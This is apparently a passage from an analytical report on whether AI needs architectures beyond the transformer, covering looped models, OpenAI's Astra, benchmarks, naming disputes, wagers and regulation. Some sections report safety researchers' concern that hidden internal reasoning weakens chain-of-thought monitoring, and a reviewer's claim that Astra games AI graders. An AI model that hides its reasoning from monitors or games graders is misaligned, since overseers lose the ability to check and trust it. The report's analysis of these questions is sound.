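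They compare this with GPT-5.6 Luna, a general OpenAI model, which scored 34.2% on its low reasoning setting for $0.04 per puzzle. BDH-CQ was about 57 times cheaper. When OpenAI cut its price by 80% in July 2026, the ratio fell to about 11, although neither model had changed. The ratio is a poor measure of compute because it compares one company's hardware cost with another's selling price, and it also leaves out the cost of training. More importantly, the general model scored higher, so this is not a task that only BDH-CQ can do.

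Engdahl and colleagues also tested what the network had learned, using new puzzles whose test grids were harder than the examples. After seeing lines extended over distances of one to three cells, BDH-CQ extended them correctly over distances of up to eight in all 48 grids. It had more trouble sorting bars by height, a trivial task for a system with a code interpreter. After examples with two to four bars, it was nearly perfect with up to five, but it got 29 of 36 grids right with six bars, 8 of 24 with seven, and 1 of 24 with eight. Adding one example with eight bars raised its score on a set of 24 eight-bar grids from 0 to 13. The difficulty was therefore partly in extending the rule to longer lists and partly in carrying it out.

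The evidence has other gaps. An audit reproduced the main score, but the auditors were co-authors of the paper and had no access to the weights. Pathway has not published the exact design or the full training recipe. Engdahl and colleagues also report that BDH-CQ solved about 60% of the puzzles in ConceptARC, a related collection, but they list ConceptARC among the training data too.

BDH-CQ shows that a small network can infer some rules from examples and apply them without any written steps, so such reasoning does not have to appear in text. Pathway trained the network only on puzzles of this kind, so the results cannot show whether the design would learn language, store facts or follow instructions as well as a transformer. They also don't show that the design is better at these puzzles, because Engdahl and colleagues report no comparison with a transformer of the same size, trained on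 the same examples with the same compute and given the same two attempts. They leave larger models and training on language to future work.

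## What released systems show, and how predictions of a barrier have fared

The controlled experiments used far less compute than today's largest models, so they cannot rule out a barrier that appears only at scale, or a design that overcomes one. Evidence from commercial systems, which do reach that scale, is harder to interpret because developers change many things at once and keep most details secret, but it can be compared with researchers' predictions.

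### Who expects a barrier, and why

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known forecast strictly about architecture. He expects a new design to improve on the transformer by as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. In the small networks that Gundlach and colleagues trained, LSTMs needed 8 to 29 times as much compute as transformers to reach the same loss, and the gap widened with scale. The successor Altman expects would therefore cut the compute needed for a training run by a large factor, and probably by more on larger runs.

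Yann LeCun's doubts go beyond architecture. Before he left Meta in 2025, he said that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (quoted in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the AI news site Transformer). LeCun wants one system that learns to predict compressed descriptions of what it sees and hears, as JEPA does, and another that acts, learns from the consequences, and applies the lessons in new situations. The second could use the first to simulate actions, which would reduce trial and error. In one early result, a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved specific objects on command without having seen them before. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend this to abstract planning, such as breaking a business goal into steps. Most of this programme concerns the training objective and the data, so LeCun could be right about LLMs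 even if the transformer is not the problem.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He also said that current models generalise much worse than people do, a weakness that could come from the architecture, the training procedure or both. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a more specific remedy in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He argued that larger networks would remain unreliable at reasoning and that developers should combine these networks with systems that manipulate explicit symbols, as ordinary programs do.

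The case for continuing on the present path is that models gain new abilities as their predictions improve. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques in modern AI draw on the intelligence that comes from training one very large predictor. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he supports this with the company's measurements of log-perplexity, another name for the loss used in the controlled experiments. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By 2027* reports the levels at which he says new abilities appeared. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use a chain of thought productively. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at 0.99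 typically gives the right token a probability of 37%, and one at 0.8 gives it 45%.

On this view, architecture matters only as one of several ways to lower the loss. Pachocki does expect new ideas, and he thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive as soon as 2027, because simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. He and LeCun therefore disagree more about whether better prediction of text and code, however developers achieve it, keeps producing the abilities people care about than about whether anyone will improve on the transformer.

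For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. The survey asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield artificial general intelligence, which roughly means human-level ability at most intellectual tasks. Most respondents (76%) said it was unlikely or very unlikely.

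The question covers much more than architecture, since "current approaches" could include the transformer, the training objective, the type of data and freezing a model's weights before release. Someone who wanted the symbolic methods Marcus proposes and someone who wanted a transformer that keeps learning after release could have given the same answer. Respondents may also have disagreed about whether training models to write long chains of thought counted as scaling or as a new approach. The survey shows that doubts about scaling were common in the field, but not how many respondents blamed the transformer.

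### Two tests that models were supposed to find hard

General claims about human-level AI are difficult to check, but some benchmarks measure a specific supposed weakness. ARC-AGI-2, the successor to ARC-AGI-1, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles that people can solve but that were very hard for AI systems when it came out in 2025. Each puzzle follows its own rule, so memorising earlier answers should help little. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 3.0% in May 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

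FrontierMath Tier 4 tests research-level mathematics. When Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Astra scored 97.6% (OpenAI gives 98%) on a corrected set of 43 problems. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch changed the problems, addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems unsolvable, a model could still have scored 58% by solving the rest, so faulty problems cannot explain a score of 5%.

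These results are strong evidence against the prediction that LLMs would stay near failure on unfamiliar puzzles or advanced mathematics. They are less clear evidence against the view that a new architecture was necessary, since Astra may have a modified design. However, most of the improvement from 3% on ARC-AGI-2 did not depend on anything particular to Astra, because Google had already reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, about seven months before Astra's release.

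The scores also don't contradict the theorems about fixed-depth transformers. Those theorems limit what a model can compute in a single pass, and reasoning models use many passes to write out long chains of thought. The scores show that a limit on a single pass can reveal little about what a complete system can do.

Advocates of scaling did not predict these results in any detail either. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began to answer long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki expects further abilities at losses between 0.7 and 0.68, but says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A prediction of "something new" at the next level of loss is hard to refute and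 gives little guidance on whether a particular weakness will disappear.

### Criticisms that have lasted

One criticism that has held up better is that a released LLM does not keep learning as a person does. Its weights stay fixed after training, as *Transformer* points out. A model can use new facts by writing notes and reading them later, but the notes do not change its weights. After a year in a job, an employee has usually acquired skills as well as notes.

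It is less clear that the transformer architecture is what prevents models from learning after release. Test-time training can already change an ordinary transformer's weights for a single task. A developer who kept those changes would have to prevent new training from damaging what the model had already learned, but freezing the weights is as much a product decision as a limit of the architecture.

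A related criticism is that AI systems need far more experience than people do. The Transformer article's writer logged 50 supervised hours of driving before getting a licence in Florida. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has driven at least 130,000 times as far on real roads.

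The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a teenager brings years of experience with moving objects and other people's intentions to the first lesson, and Waymo keeps collecting miles long after its cars can drive. The gap is still too large to dismiss. Waymo's system is not an LLM and does learn from experience, so needing a lot of data is not unique to networks trained on text. Some of the difference may still come from architecture. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that recurrent networks needed much less data than transformers to learn state tracking, and BDH-CQ could infer some visual rules from a few examples. Neither result comes close to showing that a different architecture would let a large model learn a trade in 50 hours.

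Reliability on long tasks also remains a weakness, although frontier models are improving. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), by the AI blogger Zvi, reviews GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model, and finds that it solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wants. Zvi reports that most user feedback was negative. He also says the model is good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the work matches the user's intent. If so, the fault probably lies at least partly in the reinforcement learning, where grades shape a model's behaviour. Marcus could fairly say that unreliability has lasted, but this example gives no particular reason to blame the transformer.

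### Alternative designs already in use

Several alternatives to the standard transformer have moved from research papers into released models. Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are hybrids, DeepSeek uses sparse attention, and Google has released DiffusionGemma.

Developers made most of these changes mainly to reduce cost. If one of these designs could do a class of tasks that transformers could not, its developer would have had a strong commercial reason to show it. The adoption of these designs is good evidence that they work at scale, but much weaker evidence that they bring new capabilities.

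Looped models have also reached users. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model with downloadable weights that came out in July 2026. It runs a stack of 22 layers twice, so each token passes through 44. Its developers tried a third pass, but the small improvement did not justify the slower and less stable training. Sharing one set of keys and values between the two passes halved the cache but made the model worse, so they kept separate sets. Training the looped design from scratch worked better than converting a finished transformer, so a developer who wants the full benefit may have to commit to the design before an expensive training run.

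Raschka also reports a practical problem with Ouro, the looped model that learns when to stop. The released software runs all four passes before selecting which one to use for the output, so the exit gate saves no computation.

*SMELT* (2026), which Raschka summarises, is a fairer test of looping than most earlier experiments. It compares looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models with about the same compute per token, number of parameters and cache size. Looping the middle half of the layers would normally increase the compute, so the researchers made the layers narrower. That reduced the number of parameters, so they added experts to restore it, and they adjusted the attention heads to keep the cache size comparable. The largest models had 54 billion parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors.

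The looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.07 to 1.22. That would be worth a lot of money on a large training run, and it improves on the results of Schwethelm and colleagues, whose plain looped models did worse at equal compute. But it is much smaller than the 8-fold to 29-fold advantage of small transformers over LSTMs. News coverage has sometimes suggested a much bigger saving. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. In the controlled comparisons, savings of around half or more were in stored parameters, not in the compute needed for a given result.

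### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

The most prominent claim about a new architecture in a frontier model is that OpenAI built Astra with "recurrent depth", another name for looping. *The Information* reported this on 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's launch. Hashim describes the source as an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development. *The Information* also likened the method to the looped model of Geiping and colleagues, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026).

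AI safety researchers reacted within hours, worried that more computation inside the network would leave less reasoning in text for people to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt said that, if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Kahn reports that several experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

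Pachocki replied on X that he wanted to prevent a race "kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and promised to share more about Astra's architecture later. He did not deny that Astra loops some of its layers. When Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred him to the post.

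The reply fits several designs. Raschka notes that OpenAI could have doubled the depth with ordinary layers and no loops. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders cannot convert the ratio into a number of layers. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the ratio with hypothetical numbers, 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra. The limit applies to total depth, not the number of loops, so a model that stored only 30 layers could run them all six times and still be no deeper than that hypothetical Astra.

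Kahn's account comes closer to a confirmation. He reports that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers criticised *The Information*, saying that OpenAI had limited its use of looping so that the model's reasoning would stay legible. This implies that OpenAI does use looping. However, Kahn is paraphrasing several people's remarks, and Pachocki's post, which Raschka reproduces, mentions depth but not looping.

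About a week after the launch, Raschka had found no official confirmation but thought it highly likely that Astra used some form of looping. He cited the report, Pachocki's remark about depth and promising published results. He also thought that *The Information* had overestimated the technique's importance, and that better training methods and data were probably the main reasons for Astra's performance. In a separate comment, he said the journalist might have misunderstood the method or meant a different one, since reusing layers does not by itself suppress a visible chain of thought.

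In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published by OpenAI on 10 November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reported that lower loss and some architectural changes both improve a model's ability to reason without a written chain of thought. The study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia. Its finding on architecture seems to conflict with Pachocki's post in September, which said that the decline in monitoring did not depend on changes of architecture. The two statements are compatible if lower loss would have caused a decline anyway and the architectural changes add to it.

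The study did not publicly settle whether Astra loops its layers. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), published on 5 December, cited the study but still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer, linking to the original article in *The Information*. Three months after that article, the claim still rested on one unnamed source, remarks from OpenAI that stopped short of a denial, and Kahn's paraphrase. This evidence makes the claim probable, but it is still not known how many layers OpenAI loops, how often, or how looping affects Astra's abilities.

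### Whether a jump is visible

Astra does not show the sudden rise in broad capability that one might expect if its design had broken through a barrier. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 to 15 since 2024. The difference is small and comes from only two models.

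In OpenAI's published figures, by contrast, loss has fallen roughly seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

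The index and the loss can show different trends because they measure different things. Pachocki acknowledges, in a list of the loss measure's weaknesses reported in Mint's *Explained*, that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. A fairly steady rise in the capabilities index could therefore hide a change in where the progress comes from.

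The faster fall in loss might also be partly an artefact of measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a newer model can have a higher loss per token even if it predicts the same text equally well. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the earlier part of the curve would look flatter than it should. But a tokenizer change in 2024 would not explain a faster fall after February 2026. Zvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement produced the curve's shape. Zvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

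Even if the acceleration is real, it does not point to looping as the cause. It began about seven months before Astra's launch, so Astra's design cannot have started it, although OpenAI may have used similar techniques in earlier models. According to Free Press Journal, a footnote to Pachocki's essay attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. The footnote also acknowledges that AI systems contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. The research could include changes of architecture, as well as better data and training methods.

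The size of the drop also doesn't show how much any one of these contributed. Pachocki says nobody knows the floor below which the loss cannot fall. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as a power of compute, with the same exponent as in the earlier examples, 0.05. If the floor is 0.2, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes the equivalent of about 115 times as much compute. If the floor is 0.5, it takes about 9,000 times as much. Either total could include a tenfold gain from a new architecture or no gain at all. An improvement as small as the one *SMELT* found would be far too small to see in these totals.

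Astra's most noticeable improvement could easily have come from its training data rather than its architecture. Raschka found the model especially strong at operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. He also mentions reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Mac computers on which models could practise this, and a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that OpenAI trained Astra on about 100,000 recent Nvidia chips. OpenAI advertised that Astra completes certain web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol, but that figure reflects both the new model and an updated harness. Any comparison between Astra and its predecessor therefore mixes changes in data, compute and software with whatever OpenAI changed in the network.

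The lack of a jump in the capabilities index is equally hard to interpret, because a developer can use a more efficient architecture to cut prices instead of raising scores. Hashim notes that looping would let OpenAI get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. That benefit would hardly show in an index of the best scores. Zvi's comparison of later models fits this possibility. On most of the graphs OpenAI published for GPT-6.2, its models and Anthropic's had similar top scores, but OpenAI's reached a given score at a much lower price. But prices also depend on profit margins and hardware, and OpenAI chose which graphs to publish.

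Comparing rival models gives a rough check on whether Astra's architecture gave it abilities that other designs lack. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, still ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on its index when Fable used its maximum reasoning setting. At the next setting down, according to Zvi, the leading models tied at 62 points. If looping gave Astra a decisive advantage across the tasks in that index, a rival without it should have fallen behind. But Anthropic does not publish the design of its models either, so Fable might also use loops, or it might have more layers.

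## Whether a new architecture would be called a language model

Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain whether GPT-6 Astra loops its layers, but this has hardly affected what people call it. OpenAI still uses the name "GPT", which stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and writers who accept the report about looping call the model a looped transformer. A deeper design change would be harder to describe with existing terms. The choice of name would affect which earlier findings people applied to the new system and who won certain bets about the future of AI. It would probably have less effect in law, because legislators have mostly avoided the term "language model".

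### Four criteria

The term "LLM" can be defined by a system's mechanism, training, interface or use. The mechanism definition covers large transformers. The training definition covers large networks that learned mainly by predicting text, whatever kind of layers they have. The interface definition covers systems that take in text and write text back. The use definition covers general tools that people use for essays, code and advice without retraining them for each job. ChatGPT's first models met all four definitions, so nobody had to choose between them, but some newer designs meet only a few.

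| System | Transformer mechanism | Trained mainly to predict text | Reads and writes text | General use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer (Olmo 3) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning model (DeepSeek R1) | Yes | Yes, followed by reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Hybrid (Olmo Hybrid) | Partly: a quarter of the layers use attention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Looped model (Ouro) | Yes, with reused layers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
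| Text diffusion model (LLaDA) | Yes, without the mask on later positions | Yes, but hidden tokens instead of the next one | Yes | Yes, in its chat version |
| Latent reasoner (COCONUT) | Yes, with vectors fed back | Yes | Yes, apart from its reasoning | No, a research model for a few kinds of problem |
| World model (V-JEPA 2) | Yes | No, it predicts descriptions of video | No | No |
| TypeSafe AI's Jev | Open | Open | No, according to its makers | Open |

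TypeSafe AI says that Jev cannot generate text. Jev is therefore not a language model by the interface column, but it could still be one by the other three, because a network can learn from text without being able to write any. Google's BERT, a transformer released in 2018, is a precedent. It learned by filling in missing words, and developers used it to classify documents and improve search results. Researchers called it a language model, although someone who knew only ChatGPT might not have.

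V-JEPA 2 meets only the mechanism criterion, and hardly anyone calls it an LLM, so using a transformer isn't enough for a model to be called one. The history of the term shows that using a transformer isn't necessary either.

### What people have called new designs

The name "language model" has survived two changes of mechanism because the systems still predicted text. Google researchers published *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* in 2007, ten years before the transformer. Their models were tables of how often short sequences of words occurred, not neural networks, and were compiled from as many as two trillion tokens of text. Recurrent networks later took over next-word prediction and were also called language models. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Ilya's 30 Papers to Carmack* describes about three years in which researchers added attention to recurrent networks, before the transformer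 replaced those networks in nearly all language tasks.

Mamba followed the same pattern, although its supporters had reason to stress how new it was. TWIML AI's *Mamba, Mamba-2 and Post-Transformer Architectures for Generative AI with Albert Gu* (2024) introduced one of its inventors under the label "post-transformer", which describes only the mechanism. When Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released a large Mamba model in 2024, it tried the more specific name "State Space Language Model", or SSLM, but the abbreviation never became widely used. *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, calls models that mix the two kinds of layer "hybrid language models", again adding an adjective to the old noun.

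The name "large reasoning model" caused more of a dispute. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 as a large language model trained with reinforcement learning. Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati, who had long argued that LLMs cannot plan, soon tested it on planning problems and called it a large reasoning model, or LRM. It solved 97.8% of a set of block-stacking problems, while the best ordinary LLM solved 62.6%. On a version that disguised the problems with unfamiliar words, o1 solved 52.8% and the ordinary models almost none. A difference that large reasonably justifies a new name, but the name also meant that someone who had said LLMs cannot plan could accept the result without withdrawing the claim.

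The disagreement continued with o3, o1's successor. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, attributed o3's high score on it to a change of architecture and guessed that the model searched through many possible chains of thought. Nat McAleese of OpenAI described the series as "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning. If McAleese was right, the main change was in the training procedure, and o1 was still a language model by mechanism and interface. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka also treats reasoning models as LLMs and says that "reasoning" here means only that the model explains its answer, which often makes the answer more accurate.

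Text diffusion models have changed the vocabulary in a different way. TWIML AI's *The Race to Production-Grade Diffusion LLMs with Stefano Ermon* calls Mercury 2, a commercial model from the company Inception, a "diffusion LLM" and compares it with "autoregressive LLMs", which write one token after another. There was little everyday need for the word "autoregressive" when all LLMs worked that way. Now that "LLM" covers both designs, the older one needs an adjective too.

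The term "reasoning model" probably stuck because users could see the difference. The models took longer to answer, showed some of their working and often had a separate entry in the product menu. Users would also notice the speed of diffusion models, which Inception advertises as five to ten times that of small frontier models. Someone using a Mamba model would have noticed nothing that called for a new word. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that people would still call a more efficient design an LLM, while they might give a new name to one that worked very differently for the user.

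Commercial interests also influence the choice. A start-up with an unusual design gains attention and investment by presenting it as a break with the transformer, while a company with hundreds of millions of users has more reason to present its next model as an improved version of a familiar product. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra did not mention loops. Kahn's headline called the design "novel" because his article was about safety researchers' fear that it would hide the model's reasoning. Pachocki replied to those fears by comparing Astra's depth with GPT-4's, which emphasised how little had changed. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Kahn's concerned the technique and Pachocki's the amount of computation.

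Critics of LLMs can also benefit from calling an architecture new. If a looped model succeeded where Marcus or LeCun had said LLMs would fail, a critic could reply that it was not really an LLM. That reply might be justified, but only if the critic had said beforehand which changes would make a model something other than an LLM.

### The Rush and Frankle wager

Jonathan Frankle, later chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell that the transformer would keep its lead. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on the outcome, Frankle wins if, on 1 January 2027, a "Transformer-like model" still holds the best results "in most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing".

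Rush explained his reasons for the bet in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast. He was interested in S4, the state space model that preceded Mamba, and wanted to believe that someone in a small lab could still find something radically new. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years and concluded that their core structure had not changed in any important way. Even so, he said, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." A very large model takes years of planning, so developers avoid risky changes. Rush also worried that chip makers would build hardware around the transformer, making alternatives even harder to test. He thought the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

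Frankle bases his confidence on a longer view of history. According to TubeGraph, a site that publishes machine-written summaries of podcasts, he has argued that good architectures take roughly a generation to find and that newcomers always expect the next one too soon. He also said it was unclear whether transformers were fundamentally better than LSTMs or had simply received more effort. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over small LSTMs grew with scale, which supports the view that transformers are fundamentally better.

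According to TubeGraph's summary, Frankle felt "very good" about the bet. The summary is undated, but it mentions o1, so the interview took place in late 2024 or later. Rush's most recent long interview on these subjects is The Information Bottleneck's *The Future of Coding Agents with Sasha Rush (Cursor/Cornell)* (April 2026). Its description lists one segment on architectures beyond the standard transformer and another on diffusion and world models, but doesn't mention the bet. Rush's prediction that he would lose is about four years old.

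The outcome of the bet may depend on what the word "like" means. On the podcast, the interviewer asked whether a diffusion model would count as different enough. Rush said he was not sure about one built mostly from transformer blocks and would have to discuss it with Frankle. He seems to have settled the case of mixture-of-experts models. A trader on Manifold reports asking him about them, and Rush replied that such a model is a transformer as long as its experts are.

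That answer does not settle how to treat a hybrid. Another trader asked about Jamba, an early model with both Mamba and attention layers, and got no ruling. Suppose the best model on 1 January 2027 has three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Frankle could say that it still contains attention and that its developers started from a transformer. Rush could answer that most of its layers are the kind whose promise led him to make the bet, and that the 2017 paper defined the transformer by removing recurrence. Frankle would have the better claim if the best model were looped, since a looped model uses ordinary transformer layers several times. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their designs secret, so the two men may have to settle the bet without knowing what the best model contains.

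### How forecasting questions define a transformer

Prediction markets on similar questions needed rules for such cases in advance, and those rules draw the boundary in different places. The strictest definition is in Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, which counts a model as a transformer only if attention does more than half of the mixing of information between positions, measured by the number of parameters in the relevant layers. Linear attention counts towards attention's share, but Mamba and other state space models do not.

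Whether Qwen3.5 is a transformer depends on that last distinction. It has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full-attention layer. If all four have similar numbers of mixing parameters and Gated DeltaNet counts as recurrence, attention's share is about 25%, and the model is not a transformer. But researchers commonly classify DeltaNet as linear attention, which would make the share 100% and the model a transformer.

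The boundary between the two families depends partly on how a design is described. *The End of Transformers?* (2025), a review of the alternatives, sorts them into attention variants, recurrent networks, state space models and hybrids. It puts *Transformers are RNNs* (recurrent neural networks), the paper that introduced linear attention, under attention variants rather than recurrent networks. *Transformers are SSMs* (state space models), a later paper by the inventors of Mamba, proved that some state space layers and some forms of linear attention perform the same calculation. A rule that includes one family and excludes the other would therefore both include and exclude any layer that belongs to both.

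When public information doesn't settle whether a model is a transformer, the market uses the developer's own description. The outcome could therefore depend on whether the developer sells the same network as a transformer or as "post-transformer".

Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* uses a much broader definition. The model must have self-attention or a close approximation, but it may also have recurrent layers, external memory and ways to generate several tokens at once. Qwen3.5, Ouro and LLaDA would all qualify. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* instead depends on whether the best architecture is "recognizable as a transformer with modifications". To count as a departure, an architecture must differ from the transformer at least as much as the transformer differs from recurrent networks.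 A design could fall between those two descriptions. One participant asked whether Mamba was a transformer, but no reply gave a clear ruling.

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini also proposed a test based on recognition. The question in Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs* is whether the core idea of the best model will be recognisable as an improved Llama, Meta's open transformer. Carlini adds that he would treat diffusion and state space models as new architectures. The two parts of this rule conflict for LLaDA. Its network is Llama 3's without one mask, so an engineer would recognise it, but it generates text by diffusion. Under Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, diffusion LLMs also count as different, but mixture-of-experts models do not.

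The table applies the main definitions to four designs. The entries are this report's interpretations of the published wording, not judgments by the people who wrote it.

| Definition of a transformer | Qwen3.5 (hybrid) | Ouro (looped) | LLaDA (diffusion) | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention does over half of the mixing | Depends on how one classifies DeltaNet | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-attention, with other parts allowed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
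| Recognisable as an improved Llama | Unclear | Probably | No, because it uses diffusion | No |
| "Transformer-like", as in the wager | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Probably not |

The forecasts are weak evidence of how people expect these disputes to end. Manifold traders put Frankle's chances at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On Metaculus, will_aldred and elifland's *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) covers the same date. It stood at 98% in November 2025, up from 72% in October 2024, when it had 13 forecasters. Every transformer is presumably "transformer-like", so Frankle's side should be at least as likely as the Metaculus outcome, yet its forecasts were more than 30 points lower. Doubt about what counts as "transformer-like" could lower the Manifold price, but it should affect the narrower Metaculus wording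 at least as much. The gap is more likely due to low participation and weak incentives. Only 19 people had forecast on Metaculus, and Manifold traders gain little by tying up play money until 2027.

### Kinds as clusters of properties

These definitions all set the boundary by listing parts. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued instead that many of the categories useful in science, known as natural kinds, are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of a common cause, and that no single property is essential. Blackbirds share their shape, song and behaviour because they descend from common ancestors and breed with one another, and an albino blackbird is still a blackbird. Because of these shared causes, a biologist who learns how a few blackbirds digest food can reasonably expect the same of the rest, including the albino.

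On this account, a label is useful when findings about some of the things it covers also hold for others. LLMs share several traits that allow this. They tend to write fluently, recall many facts, respond to small changes in a prompt and state false things with confidence. Most of these traits plausibly come from training on huge amounts of human text, so a hybrid or a diffusion model trained on the same text would probably share them. Other traits come from the architecture. For example, the transformer's growing cache comes from attention, so a purely recurrent model lacks it.

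Researchers can test whether a particular finding holds across designs. Zhu and colleagues did so for the capacity to store facts, which looping did not change. For that purpose, looped and ordinary transformers belong together. For the number of steps that a given set of layers can perform in one pass, they don't, since looping exists to change that number. (The findings that matter for safety evaluations need the same kind of check.)

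One objection is that Boyd's account alone does not specify which causes define a kind. The philosopher Carl Craver argued in 2009 that people's interests partly determine where one mechanism ends and whether two mechanisms are of the same type. If someone takes text training to be the common cause, LLaDA and Mamba are LLMs and V-JEPA 2 is not. If someone takes attention to be the cause, LLaDA and V-JEPA 2 belong together and Mamba doesn't.

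The objection shows that there need not be one correct answer to whether a new system is an LLM, but it weakens the practical advice less. Someone who wants to apply an old finding to a new design can identify the cause of that finding and check whether it is still present in the new design. However, researchers often do not know the cause, and in that case the shared label is only weak evidence that the finding will carry over.

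### What the law covers

Legislators have mostly avoided naming a mechanism. The press and the legal profession are less careful with categories. *Blueprints for Brains*, a podcast episode from the American law firm Paul, Weiss, discusses transformers, JEPA and diffusion models as three "generative AI architectures" and explores how they overlap. A statute that used these categories could place LLaDA in two of them, since it is a transformer that uses diffusion.

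The European Union's AI Act instead regulates general-purpose AI models. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many other systems. The definition mentions large-scale training on unlabelled data as a typical feature but does not require it, and it does not mention attention or next-token prediction.

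The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, which explain how the Commission interprets the definition, do refer to language. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission's reason for emphasizing language is that a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. A model that meets the rule but can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, falls outside the definition, while one that fails it can still qualify if it is general enough.

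The rule makes architecture irrelevant for most of the designs in the first table, because they generate language. This is true of hybrids, looped models and diffusion models, and also of latent reasoners, even if they never write out their reasoning. But the rule would not cover a large world model that only plans a robot's movements. It also would not cover Jev if its makers are right that it cannot generate text, and if it also does not produce speech, images or video. In those cases regulators would have to show that the system was actually general, which takes more work than adding up computing operations.

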